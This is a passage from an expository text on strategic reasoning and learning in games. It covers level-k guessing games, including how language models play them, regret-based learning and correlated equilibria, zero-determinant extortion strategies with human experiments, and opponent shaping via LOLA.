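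The standard test is a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Random picks average 50, so a level-1 player chooses two-thirds of 50, about 33. A level-2 player chooses 22, a level-3 player 15, and a level-*k* player 50 × (2/3)^*k*, which shrinks towards 0 as *k* grows. If players may choose fractions, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

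Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, had 67 people play this game in groups of 15 to 18, for a prize of about $13 a round. Their first guesses averaged 37, and nobody chose 0. Almost half chose numbers near 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth reasoned further. Two-thirds of the average was about 25, so the level-2 players, who chose numbers near 22, came closest. A player who expected everyone else to play the equilibrium, and so chose 0, would have lost.

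The same groups played four rounds and saw all the numbers after each. By the fourth round the group averages had fallen to between 3 and 17, though the players were reasoning much as before, from a lower starting point. When Nagel measured each guess from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common depth was still two steps in every round. Most of the players' adjustments fitted a simple rule: those who had not cut far enough below the last average cut further next time, and those who had cut too far cut less.

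A high guess may come from misunderstanding the game rather than from a belief about other people. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the safe choice whatever the other player thinks. Yet *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which only 10 per cent of undergraduates and 37 per cent of people attending conferences on decision-making chose 0. Many of the others had apparently misunderstood the game.

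### Language models in guessing games

Alekseenko and colleagues also gave five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, 16 versions of the guessing game. The models guessed lower than the people in the original experiments, but they too missed the solution to the two-player game. Their guesses averaged around 18, compared with 37 for people, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). A guess of 18 is too low to win against human players, since the winning number is about 25.

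Some models adjust to their opponents. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models and found that 21 guessed lower against other AI models than against humans. Those 21 had a median guess of 20 against humans and 0 against AI. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but a model could also guess lower against AI because its training text describes computers as more logical than people.

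People make a similar adjustment. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports a paid laboratory experiment in which people guessed lower against language models than against other people, mainly because more of them chose 0. Their two opponents, early versions of ChatGPT and Claude, had both chosen 50. The people who chose 0 had the wrong model of their opponents but still won, because any number below 50 wins against two guesses of 50.

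Newer models are not clearly better at this. In *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 20 models played the guessing game against recorded human guesses. The best, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, won 17 per cent of sessions. The much newer GPT-5.6 Sol won 10 per cent, although it answered 95 per cent of the questions in an economics contest correctly, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-4.1. A model can evidently know the theory and still misjudge how far real people will follow it.

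*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) separates two skills that the guessing game mixes. In one of its four games, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it, with a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on, so each level has its own number. When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, three of the four models chose the right action in 71 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only about half, usually because it stopped reasoning one step too early.

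The models then had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. They still chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time in the game just described, but less than 3 per cent of the time in a bargaining game. They were much less reliable at responding to a level they had to infer than at calculating a best response several levels up.

*Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, however, places its models at levels 0 to 1, below people. Teo found that larger versions of the older Qwen 2.5 model reasoned more deeply, but that models of every size failed to revise their beliefs about the other players during a repeated game. A language model's level therefore seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the game, and people's levels also vary from game to game.

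### Fictitious play

An agent can also ignore how others think and count what they do. In fictitious play, for example, it responds to how often others have taken each action so far. The bad forecasts this produces lower its average payoff only slightly in matching pennies, but they can cause large losses when agents meet at a crossing.

Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing every day, and each can go or wait:

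| | Other goes | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | −10, −10 | 1, 0 |
| **Wait** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

In two of the equilibria, one driver goes and the other waits. In a third, each goes with probability 1/11, so the expected payoff from going is 10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 10 = 0, the same as from waiting.

Now suppose both use fictitious play, and both go on the first day and crash. Each has seen the other go every time, so each waits until the other's share of "go" falls below one in eleven. This happens for both on the same day, so both go on day 13 and crash again. They crash again on days 24 and 35, and every eleventh day after that.

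Each driver's share of "go" settles at 1/11, as in the third equilibrium, so watching only one driver would not reveal a problem. But the drivers average −0.91 a day instead of 0 because they always go on the same days. Each forecasts a 1-in-11 chance that the other will go, when on any given day the other is certain to go or certain to wait. A little randomness in their choices would break the pattern. In some other games, even the shares don't settle. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave an example with three actions per player in which fictitious play moves through longer and longer cycles.

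### Regret

Either driver would have done better by always waiting. Regret measures this kind of loss. After *T* rounds, an agent's regret is the average amount by which the best single action would have beaten what the agent actually did:

*R* = max over *b* of (1/*T*) Σ [*u*(*b*, *o*ₜ) − *u*(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)]

Here *a*ₜ is the agent's action in round *t*, *o*ₜ is what the others did, *u* is the agent's payoff, and the sum runs over all *T* rounds. Each driver's regret is about 0.91, since always waiting would have earned 0.

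James Hannan proved in the 1950s that an agent can drive its regret to zero whatever the others do. One modern method, Hedge, gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with the total payoff it would have earned so far, and picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and there are *n* actions, a well-tuned version has an expected regret of at most √(ln *n* / 2*T*) after *T* rounds. With two actions, that is less than 0.02 after 1,000 rounds. The proof that rational players may never learn to predict each other doesn't apply to Hedge, because Hedge makes no forecasts and randomises even when one action looks slightly better. The agent also doesn't need to know what the others want.

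A finer measure is conditional regret, which compares two particular actions. It is the average gain the agent would have made by playing *b* every time it played *a*:

*R*(*a*→*b*) = (1/*T*) Σ [*u*(*b*, *o*ₜ) − *u*(*a*, *o*ₜ)], summed over the rounds in which it played *a*

In the ten rounds of matching pennies in the earlier table, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Odd showed heads five times and won once, for a total of −3. Tails in those rounds would have earned 3, so Odd's regret for heads is 6/10 = 0.6. Odd also showed tails five times and won twice, for a total of −1. Heads would have earned 1, so the regret for tails is 0.2.

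Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, turned this measure into a rule called regret matching. An agent switches from its last action to another with a probability proportional to its regret, and otherwise repeats the last one. Odd showed heads in round ten, so if the rule divides regrets by 3, Odd switches to tails in the next round with probability 0.2 and otherwise shows heads again. If all the agents follow this rule, their conditional regrets shrink to zero.

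### A traffic light as an equilibrium

When this happens, average play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Some device draws a combination of actions at random, with probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each agent only its own action. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

A traffic light can do this at the crossing. Suppose it shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver gets green half the time. A driver who sees green knows the other will wait, so going earns 1 and waiting earns 0. A driver who sees red knows the other will go, so waiting earns 0 and going earns −10. Both therefore obey, never crash, and average 0.5 each. Without a signal, the only equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy gives each an average of 0 and causes a crash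 about once in 121 meetings.

Agents that learn from regret have no traffic light, but their shared history can play the same part. Let *z*(*a*, *o*) be the share of past rounds in which the agent played *a* and the others played *o*. Grouping identical rounds together turns conditional regret into

*R*(*a*→*b*) = Σ *z*(*a*, *o*) [*u*(*b*, *o*) − *u*(*a*, *o*)], summed over everything the others might do

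If a device picked a past round at random and told each agent to repeat its action from that round, the formula would give exactly what an agent would gain by playing *b* whenever the device told it to play *a*. If no agent has any conditional regret, no agent would gain by disobeying the device, so the shares of past play form a correlated equilibrium.

Removing the simpler kind of regret, as Hedge does, leads to a weaker result called a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which an agent must decide whether to obey before it hears its instruction. A driver who would agree in advance to follow a traffic light might still want to ignore it on seeing red.

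### What low regret does not promise

A correlated equilibrium can be a bad one. Suppose a faulty light shows red to both drivers 80 per cent of the time and green to each of them alone 10 per cent of the time. A driver who sees red knows the other has a one-in-nine chance of seeing green. Going anyway would earn 8/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 10 = −0.22 on average, so both drivers obey the light and spend most of their time waiting at an empty crossing. Each averages 0.1 instead of 0.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both agents to defect, so agents without regret end up defecting.

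Regret also leaves out how others react, because the formula keeps their past actions fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects against an opponent that cooperates until the first defection has no regret. The agent earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while cooperating against those same moves would have earned 3 and then 0. But cooperating would have kept the opponent cooperating, and the agent would have earned 3 every round. For the same reason, an opponent that knows an agent's learning rule may be able to exploit that agent.

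The agents' choices may also never settle. The shares of past rounds in which they played each combination of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, but this set usually has infinitely many members, and the shares may keep drifting among them.

### Why no general rule reaches a Nash equilibrium

A learning rule is uncoupled if each agent adjusts its strategy using its own payoffs and everyone's behaviour, but not the others' payoffs. Regret matching and fictitious play are both uncoupled. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that no uncoupled rule in which agents adjust their mixed strategies smoothly, without randomness, and on the basis of current strategies alone leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. Such rules fail because an agent must adjust in the same way in any two games that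 give it the same payoffs, although the other agents' payoffs may put the equilibrium in different places.

Agents can get round this by using randomness and memory. The hypothesis-testing agents described earlier are uncoupled, and they spend most of their time near an equilibrium because they keep trying new hypotheses at random until one fits. But Hart and Mansour (2010) proved in *How Long to Equilibrium?* that, in the worst case, the time uncoupled agents need to reach a Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with their number. The time they need to reach a correlated equilibrium grows much more slowly.

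Agents that know everyone's payoffs can still fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. *An Impossibility Theorem in Game Dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) considers rules for updating strategies that can depend on the whole game, but must be continuous and determine the next strategies from the current ones. It proves that in some games, every such rule fails to reach a Nash equilibrium from at least some starting points. Those games are unusual, because small changes to their payoffs would alter their structure. But the result for approximate equilibria covers a set of games large enough that a randomly chosen game could be in it, provided the approximation must be fairly close.

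Learning can even be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until long-range prediction is impossible. *Chaos in Learning a Simple Two-Person Game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) models two players of rock-paper-scissors who gradually favour whatever has worked best. From some starting points their strategies move in regular loops, and from others they wander chaotically. Each player's long-run average still matches the equilibrium, so a chaotic learner can have almost no regret even though its play cannot be predicted far ahead. *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games* (Galla and Farmer, 2013) shows that chaos is common in games with many actions when the players' interests conflict and they have long memories.

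### The El Farol bar

In the guessing game, a forecast can come true because everyone shares it. If everyone expects 0, everyone chooses 0. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, devised a problem in which this can't happen. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, and the evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. They know only the past attendance figures. If everyone forecasts 30, all 100 go, and if everyone forecasts 80, nobody does. Any forecasting method would therefore fail once everybody used it.

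Arthur simulated people who each had a handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as five weeks ago". Each person kept score of all their rules and acted on the one that had been most accurate lately. Average attendance always converged to 60. At any time, about 40 per cent of the rules in use forecast more than 60 and the rest forecast less, but the rules in each group kept changing. Cycles in attendance disappeared quickly, because people who expected a crowd every third week stayed at home that week.

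This balance corrects itself. If 70 per cent of the rules in use forecast a crowd, only 30 people go, and people come to trust rules that forecast about 30. This works only if people have different rules. If every available rule forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week. The simulation contained no randomness once it had started, yet attendance looked random. The economist Eduardo Zambrano later explained this by showing that the pattern of attendance comes to resemble the game's mixed equilibria, in which everyone chooses at random whether to go.

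Attendance can average 60 even when people coordinate poorly. If each person independently went with probability 0.6, attendance would average 60 but would typically be about 5 too high or too low. The bar would be too crowded, with more than 60 people, in over 40 per cent of weeks, and would often have room to spare in the others.

Copies of one language model can do worse than chance in a game that rewards being in the minority. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides. Each agent on the less crowded side gained 1 point, and each of the others lost 1. Agents that tossed coins would average about −0.25. Eleven copies of the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite averaged −0.26, but eleven copies of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged −0.40 because they tended to choose the same side. In mixed groups, a single Pro agent did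 slightly better than the ten Flash-Lite agents, though the difference was well within the noise, while six Pro agents did clearly worse than the five Flash-Lite agents. This was a small pilot, with at most three runs of each set-up.

Chong and colleagues then gave every agent a private random number, which it could have used like a coin toss to avoid following the crowd. Six Pro agents still did worse than the others, and few choices seemed to depend on the number. In the accompanying mathematical model, randomising preserves the stronger agents' advantage only if they do it more often as their share of the group grows.

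## How far one agent can control another's payoff

An agent that forecasts badly can still influence others by reacting to what they do. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best-known strategy of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this game around 1980, and tit-for-tat won both. According to *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, Axelrod found that successful strategies never defected first, retaliated, forgave, and were easy for an opponent to understand.

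Tit-for-tat works badly when agents make mistakes. If two agents both use it and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another accident breaks the pattern. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

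Many other strategies can support cooperation. The folk theorem states that if agents care enough about later rounds, a Nash equilibrium can produce any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each agent gets more than the lowest payoff the other could force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this includes every feasible pair in which both get more than 1. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) point out in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* that one agent earns more than the other in most of these equilibria. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach.

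Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one agent can partly control another's payoff on its own. Press, a computational scientist, came across the idea by accident. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), an exchange on the website Edge, he recalled that a computer search kept crashing on certain strategies because the program wrongly assumed that each player's strategy always affects that player's own score. The physicist Freeman Dyson worked out the general equations within a day.

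### A strategy that remembers one round

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round: both agents cooperated, only the agent itself cooperated, only the partner cooperated, or neither did. The opening move makes no difference in the long run. Tit-for-tat is a memory-one strategy with the probabilities 1, 0, 1 and 0.

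Suppose instead that an agent cooperates with probability 9/13 after mutual cooperation, with probability 7/13 after defecting while its partner cooperated, and otherwise never. Press and Dyson call strategies of this type extortionate. Mutual defection pays each agent 1, and an agent's surplus is whatever it earns above that. In the long run, the extortionate agent's surplus is exactly three times its partner's, whatever the partner does.

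*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a short proof, which the table below applies to this example. The table counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for instance, the extortioner's value goes from 1 to an average of 9/13, a change of −4/13.

| Who cooperated | Extortioner's payoff | Partner's payoff | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change | Extortioner's surplus minus 3 × partner's |
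|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 9/13 | −4/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extortioner | 0 | 5 | 0 | −13/13 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the partner | 5 | 0 | 7/13 | +7/13 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

In every row, the last number is 13 times the change in the extortioner's chance of cooperating. That chance always stays between 0 and 1, so however long the game lasts, the changes add up on average to no more than 1, and the numbers in the last column add up to no more than 13. The gap between the extortioner's surplus and three times the partner's is therefore at most 0.22 a round over 60 rounds, and at most 0.03 a round over 500.

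This argument holds whatever the partner does, even if it remembers the last thousand rounds, plays at random or keeps changing its strategy.

The partner's strategy still determines how large both surpluses are. If the partner always defects, both agents get 1. If it tosses a coin every round, it averages 1.52 and the extortioner 2.56. If it always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, so the partner averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the others, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. The partner's surplus is then 10/11, a third of the extortioner's 30/11. No strategy earns the partner more, so its best response is to cooperate every time.

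### Extortionate, generous and equalizing strategies

Press and Dyson call the whole family zero-determinant strategies, because their own proof makes a certain determinant (a number calculated from a square table of numbers) equal to zero. The general recipe follows the example. Choose a linear relation between the two payoffs, written so that one side is zero, and make the change in each row proportional to the other side:

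change = *φ* (*α* × own payoff + *β* × partner's payoff + *γ*)

If some value of *φ* keeps all four probabilities between 0 and 1, the agent can enforce the relation *α* × own average + *β* × partner's average + *γ* = 0. In the example, *φ* is 1/13, *α* is 1, *β* is −3 and *γ* is 2.

An extortioner can demand more than three times the partner's surplus, but its gains soon level off. If it demands five times the partner's surplus, the best scores are 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the partner. As this factor grows without limit, the extortioner's best score approaches only 4.33, while the partner's falls towards 1, leaving the partner no reason to cooperate. With a factor of 1, the two surpluses are equal, and tit-for-tat is one strategy that enforces this. The change in its cooperation from one round to the next is always one fifth of the difference between the two players' payoffs.

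Generous strategies instead link how far each agent's payoff falls below 3, the payoff each would get from mutual cooperation, and the generous agent bears the larger share of any shortfall. For example, one such agent always cooperates unless the partner has just defected. It then cooperates with probability .182 if it had cooperated itself, and .364 if both had defected. This makes its shortfall three times the partner's. Against a partner who always defects, the agent averages 0.69 and the partner 2.23. If the partner always cooperates, both get 3, so cooperating is the partner's best response here too.

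*Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) places extortionate and generous strategies in one family, whose baseline payoff ranges from 1 (extortionate) to 3 (generous). A strategy earns its baseline payoff when it plays against itself, as Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) explain in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*.

A third kind, the equalizer, can fix the partner's average payoff at any value from 1 to 3. An agent that cooperates with probabilities .99, .97, .02 and .01, in the order of the table, holds its partner to an average of exactly 2. The partner's choices cannot change its own score, but they can move the equalizer's score anywhere between 0.75 and 3.67. If both agents know about such strategies, each can set the other's payoff to 3, which Press described on Edge as an enforceable treaty. Neither can then gain by defecting, and each can lower the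 other's score in response to a violation.

*Autocratic Strategies for Iterated Games with Arbitrary Action Spaces* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) extends these results beyond endless games with only two actions. They also hold when agents choose how much to contribute, and when agents value later rounds less, provided they still give those rounds enough weight.

### People against four programs

A partner that keeps adjusting its play towards higher payoffs, as many learning programs do, tends to end up cooperating fully with an extortioner. People may not cooperate as readily. Press and Dyson expected that a partner who believed the extortioner could change strategy would treat the game as an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Refusing lowers the partner's own payoff, but the extortioner might make a better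 offer next time.

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The instructions did not include what kind of opponent the students faced or how long the game would last. Payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, converted in the table to the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0.

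| Program | Both cooperated | Only the program cooperated | Only the person cooperated | Neither cooperated | Program's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong extortion** | .692 | 0 | .538 | 0 | 1.92 |
| **Mild extortion** | .857 | 0 | .786 | 0 | 2.08 |
| **Mild generosity** | 1 | .077 | 1 | .154 | 2.35 |
| **Strong generosity** | 1 | .182 | 1 | .364 | 2.37 |

The four middle columns give each program's probability of cooperating after each result. As the theory predicts, both extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, and both generous programs earned less. Yet the generous programs earned about 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with them in 67.7 per cent of rounds, compared with 34.2 per cent for the extortionate programs. The strong extortioner averaged 1.92, about half of the 3.73 it would have averaged with a fully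 cooperative partner.

The gap in cooperation widened during the game. Cooperation with generous programs rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Cooperation with extortionate programs rose from 30 to 40 per cent, an increase that could easily be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing an extortionate program never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing a generous program.

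Money doesn't explain why people refused to cooperate with the strong extortioner, since they had slightly more to gain from cooperating with it than with the strongly generous program. Moving from constant defection to constant cooperation would have raised a person's average payoff by 0.91 against the extortioner and by 0.77 against the generous program. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the refusals as costly punishment. A person who cooperated 10 percentage points less often with the strong extortioner lost about 0.11 a round, while the program lost 0.29. More than half the participants said afterwards that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

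Simple reciprocity could have produced much of the same pattern without any intention to punish. People cooperated 81 per cent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 per cent of the time after it had defected, which is close to tit-for-tat. An agent playing tit-for-tat enforces equal surpluses, while the extortioner enforces a ratio of three to one. Both conditions can hold only if both surpluses are zero, so the two agents end up defecting forever. Against a generous program, tit-for-tat leads to full cooperation.

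### When people give in

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that the students in Germany had too little time to learn and were also affected by not knowing what they were facing. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, they repeated the experiment with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China, using only the strong programs. Half the students played 60 rounds and half played 500. Half knew that their opponent was a fixed computer program, while the others heard only that it was a "fixed opponent".

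When the game was long and people knew they were playing a program, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round and the generous one 2.26. The payoff relation that the extortionate program enforces implies that its human partners averaged about 1.65. Half the extortionate programs averaged more than the 3 that constant mutual cooperation would have earned them. People cooperated about equally with both kinds of program (68 and 65 per cent), and their cooperation with the extortionate one rose from 56 per cent in the first hundred rounds to 76 per cent in the last hundred.

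Neither a long game nor people's knowledge that they were playing a program was enough by itself for the extortionate program to earn more than the generous one. When people knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. When people did not know, the generous program earned more in the short game, and its lead was even larger in the long one because people cooperated less and less with the extortionate program over time.

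Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from a person. There is also a strategic reason to give in, because refusing to cooperate makes sense if it might lead the extortioner to relent, and a fixed program never will. Press and Dyson made the same point about an extortioner who sets a strategy and then leaves. Someone who knows the strategy is fixed can stop punishing and look for the response that earns the most. Finding it takes many rounds, because defecting always earns more in the current round and the extortioner's reply is partly random. The German students did not know that resistance was useless, or how long they had to make it work. Wang and colleagues left open whether people would also give in to a human opponent who never changed strategy.

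### People as extortioners

People seldom extort one another without a special reason. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019), pairs of students played 49 rounds. In games with no bonus for out-earning the partner, nine players behaved roughly as a generous strategy requires, and there was no sign of extortion. In other games, a player could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10 per cent more than the partner. Many of those who won the bonus behaved like extortioners and did not become more cooperative when their partners retaliated. Without the bonus, these players would have earned less than the generous players.

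Extortion also requires self-restraint. Once the partner always cooperates, an extortioner earning 3.73 could earn 5 by always defecting, at least until the partner reacted. D'Arcangelo and colleagues studied this temptation in a related game where only one of the two players can extort. Some partners saw only what that player had done in the previous round, while others saw how often the player had cooperated so far. When partners saw the frequency, 34 per cent of the potential extortioners averaged more than the payoff for mutual cooperation, and 59 per cent did so in a version where they programmed their strategy in advance. When partners saw only the last action, nobody did. A single defection looks the same whether a player defects a quarter of the time or always, so these partners could not hold a player to a particular rate of defection.

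### Extortioners in a population

The "evolutionary opponent" in Press and Dyson's title is one that keeps adjusting its strategy to earn more. The mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak objected on Edge that such an opponent adapts but does not evolve, because evolution happens to populations. In a population, successful strategies spread by reproduction or imitation, so the players who use them meet each other more often. When two extortioners meet and each insists on three times the other's surplus, neither gets any surplus and both earn 1.

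Adami and Hintze (2013), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, showed that equalizers have a similar problem. They matched the equalizer that holds its partner's payoff to 2 with win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. The equalizer wins each match 2.45 to 2. But it also holds other equalizers to 2, while players of win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 from one another. In the simulations, the players of win-stay, lose-shift drove the equalizers to extinction from every starting mix tested.

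Extortion can still succeed in special circumstances. In a very small population, it can help because beating one's neighbour matters more than getting a high payoff. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that this advantage disappeared in populations of more than about ten. They also simulated two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, where extortioners never play one another. The population that adapted more slowly came to extort the other and took more than 90 per cent of the surplus on average. Adami and Hintze considered extortioners that recognise one another and cooperate among themselves, but expected the advantage to be brief because other strategies would evolve to counter the recognition.

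Extortioners can also help cooperation get started. They earn the same as constant defectors when the two meet, so they can spread among defectors by chance. A cooperator surrounded by extortioners earns 1.91, while the extortioners earn 1 from each other, so cooperators can then spread too. When Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen removed extortioners from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size. *Evolution of extortion in structured populations* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) likewise describes extortion as a "Trojan horse" in populations where individuals play only with their neighbours.

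Generous strategies last much better. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) simulated populations that could evolve any memory-one strategy. All but the very small populations spent more than a hundred times longer near the most robust generous strategies than chance would predict. In a large population, however, generous strategies resist replacement only if they are not too forgiving, meaning that the generous player's shortfall is no more than about twice the partner's.

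### What the partner still decides

None of these strategies lets an agent choose its partner's actions. An extortioner enforces a linear relation between the two payoffs, but the partner's actions determine where on that line the payoffs fall. An agent can't fix its own payoff either. A partner who always defects holds it to at most 1, and one who always cooperates gives it at least 3, so no strategy can guarantee the same score against both. The strong extortioner could therefore earn 1.92 from the students in Germany and 2.94 from those in China using the same rules. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (Ueda, 2026) attributes the cooperation that these strategies produce to the opponent's learning, not its rationality. On this view, the strategies turn the old problem of how cooperation emerges into a problem of controlling other agents.

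A partner can exert the same kind of control in return. When an extortioner with a factor of 3 meets the strongly generous strategy, each enforces its own line, and the lines cross where the extortioner gets 2.5 and its partner 1.5. If the extortioner lowers its factor to 2, it gets 2.6, and if it lowers it to 1, both get 3. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, call strategies with this effect "unbending", because an extortioner who wants to earn more has to become fair. Win-stay, lose-shift is another example. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) identifies a further one, which a machine-learning algorithm had optimised for the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The outcome depends on which side holds its strategy fixed while the other adapts.

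All of this assumes that the partner has to keep playing. In *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, Kangas (2026) lets either agent leave after any round. The extortioner's ratio holds only because later rounds at −4 and −13 balance the rounds in which it exploits the partner, which count +7 in the table above. A partner who can leave can prevent those later rounds. Kangas proves that, in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent then cannot enforce any relation that involves only the two total payoffs. It can still enforce relations that include the length of the game, but only by cooperating with the same probability in every round, whatever has happened. For example, if it always defects, its own total plus four times the partner's equals 5 times the number of rounds, but the partner can end the game after the first round.

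## How agents influence what others learn

An extortioner follows a fixed rule and earns most when its partner adapts. An agent that changes its strategy over time can influence a learning partner in further ways. Shaping means acting to change what another agent learns, and therefore what it does later.

### Shaping and reacting

Tit-for-tat reacts to the partner's last move. A shaper may do the same, but it chooses its reactions by considering how they will affect the partner's learning. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner cooperates at random in half the rounds and occasionally adjusts this share in whichever direction raises its average payoff. An agent could cooperate with probability 0.5 every round, or it could cooperate with probability 0.9 after the partner has cooperated and 0.1 after the partner has defected. Under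 either rule, the agent cooperates half the time, and both sides average 2.25 per round until the partner adjusts its share.

The two rules lead the partner to learn opposite behaviour. Against the coin, raising its share of cooperation from 50 to 60 per cent would lower the partner's payoff by 0.15 a round, so it cooperates less and less, and the agent's average payoff falls to 0.5. Against the second rule, the same change would raise the partner's payoff by about 0.12 a round, so it ends up always cooperating. The agent then averages 3.2 and the partner 2.7. An agent that took the partner's present strategy as fixed would rate the two rules equally and prefer constant defection to both.

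It can be hard to tell whether an agent is shaping its partner's learning or just playing a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*. They used reinforcement learning to find a rule for revising an agent's strategy after each match of 20 rounds. An agent using this rule then played 50 matches against a simple learner. At first both cooperated about half the time, but by the end the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the agent in only 16.4 per cent. When the matches were replayed with the agent using its final strategy from the start, the learner cooperated in just 14.1 per cent of rounds. The agent had therefore taught the learner to cooperate by changing its strategy between matches, which the final strategy alone could not do.

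### Learning with opponent-learning awareness

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) brought shaping into reinforcement learning with a method called LOLA. They compared it with a naive learner, which treats the other agent's strategy as fixed and changes its own in small steps towards a higher payoff.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' strategies, such as their probabilities of cooperating after each possible result, and let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be their expected payoffs. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise *V*₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent imagines that the other agent is about to take one naive learning step, and adjusts θ₁ to raise its payoff after that step:

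*V*₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = *η* ∇₂*V*₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂*V*₂ is the direction of change in θ₂ that raises the other agent's payoff fastest, and *η* is the size of the step. Because the step depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can change it by changing its own strategy. In the example above, the other agent steps towards defection against the coin and towards cooperation against the second rule.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) in a prisoner's dilemma where each player scored −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, so they nearly always defected. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. In matching pennies, LOLA agents settled on 50:50 play in almost every run, and naive learners never did. A LOLA agent accounts for the fact that exploiting a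 predictable opponent would make it predictable too, which may be why it holds back from doing so.

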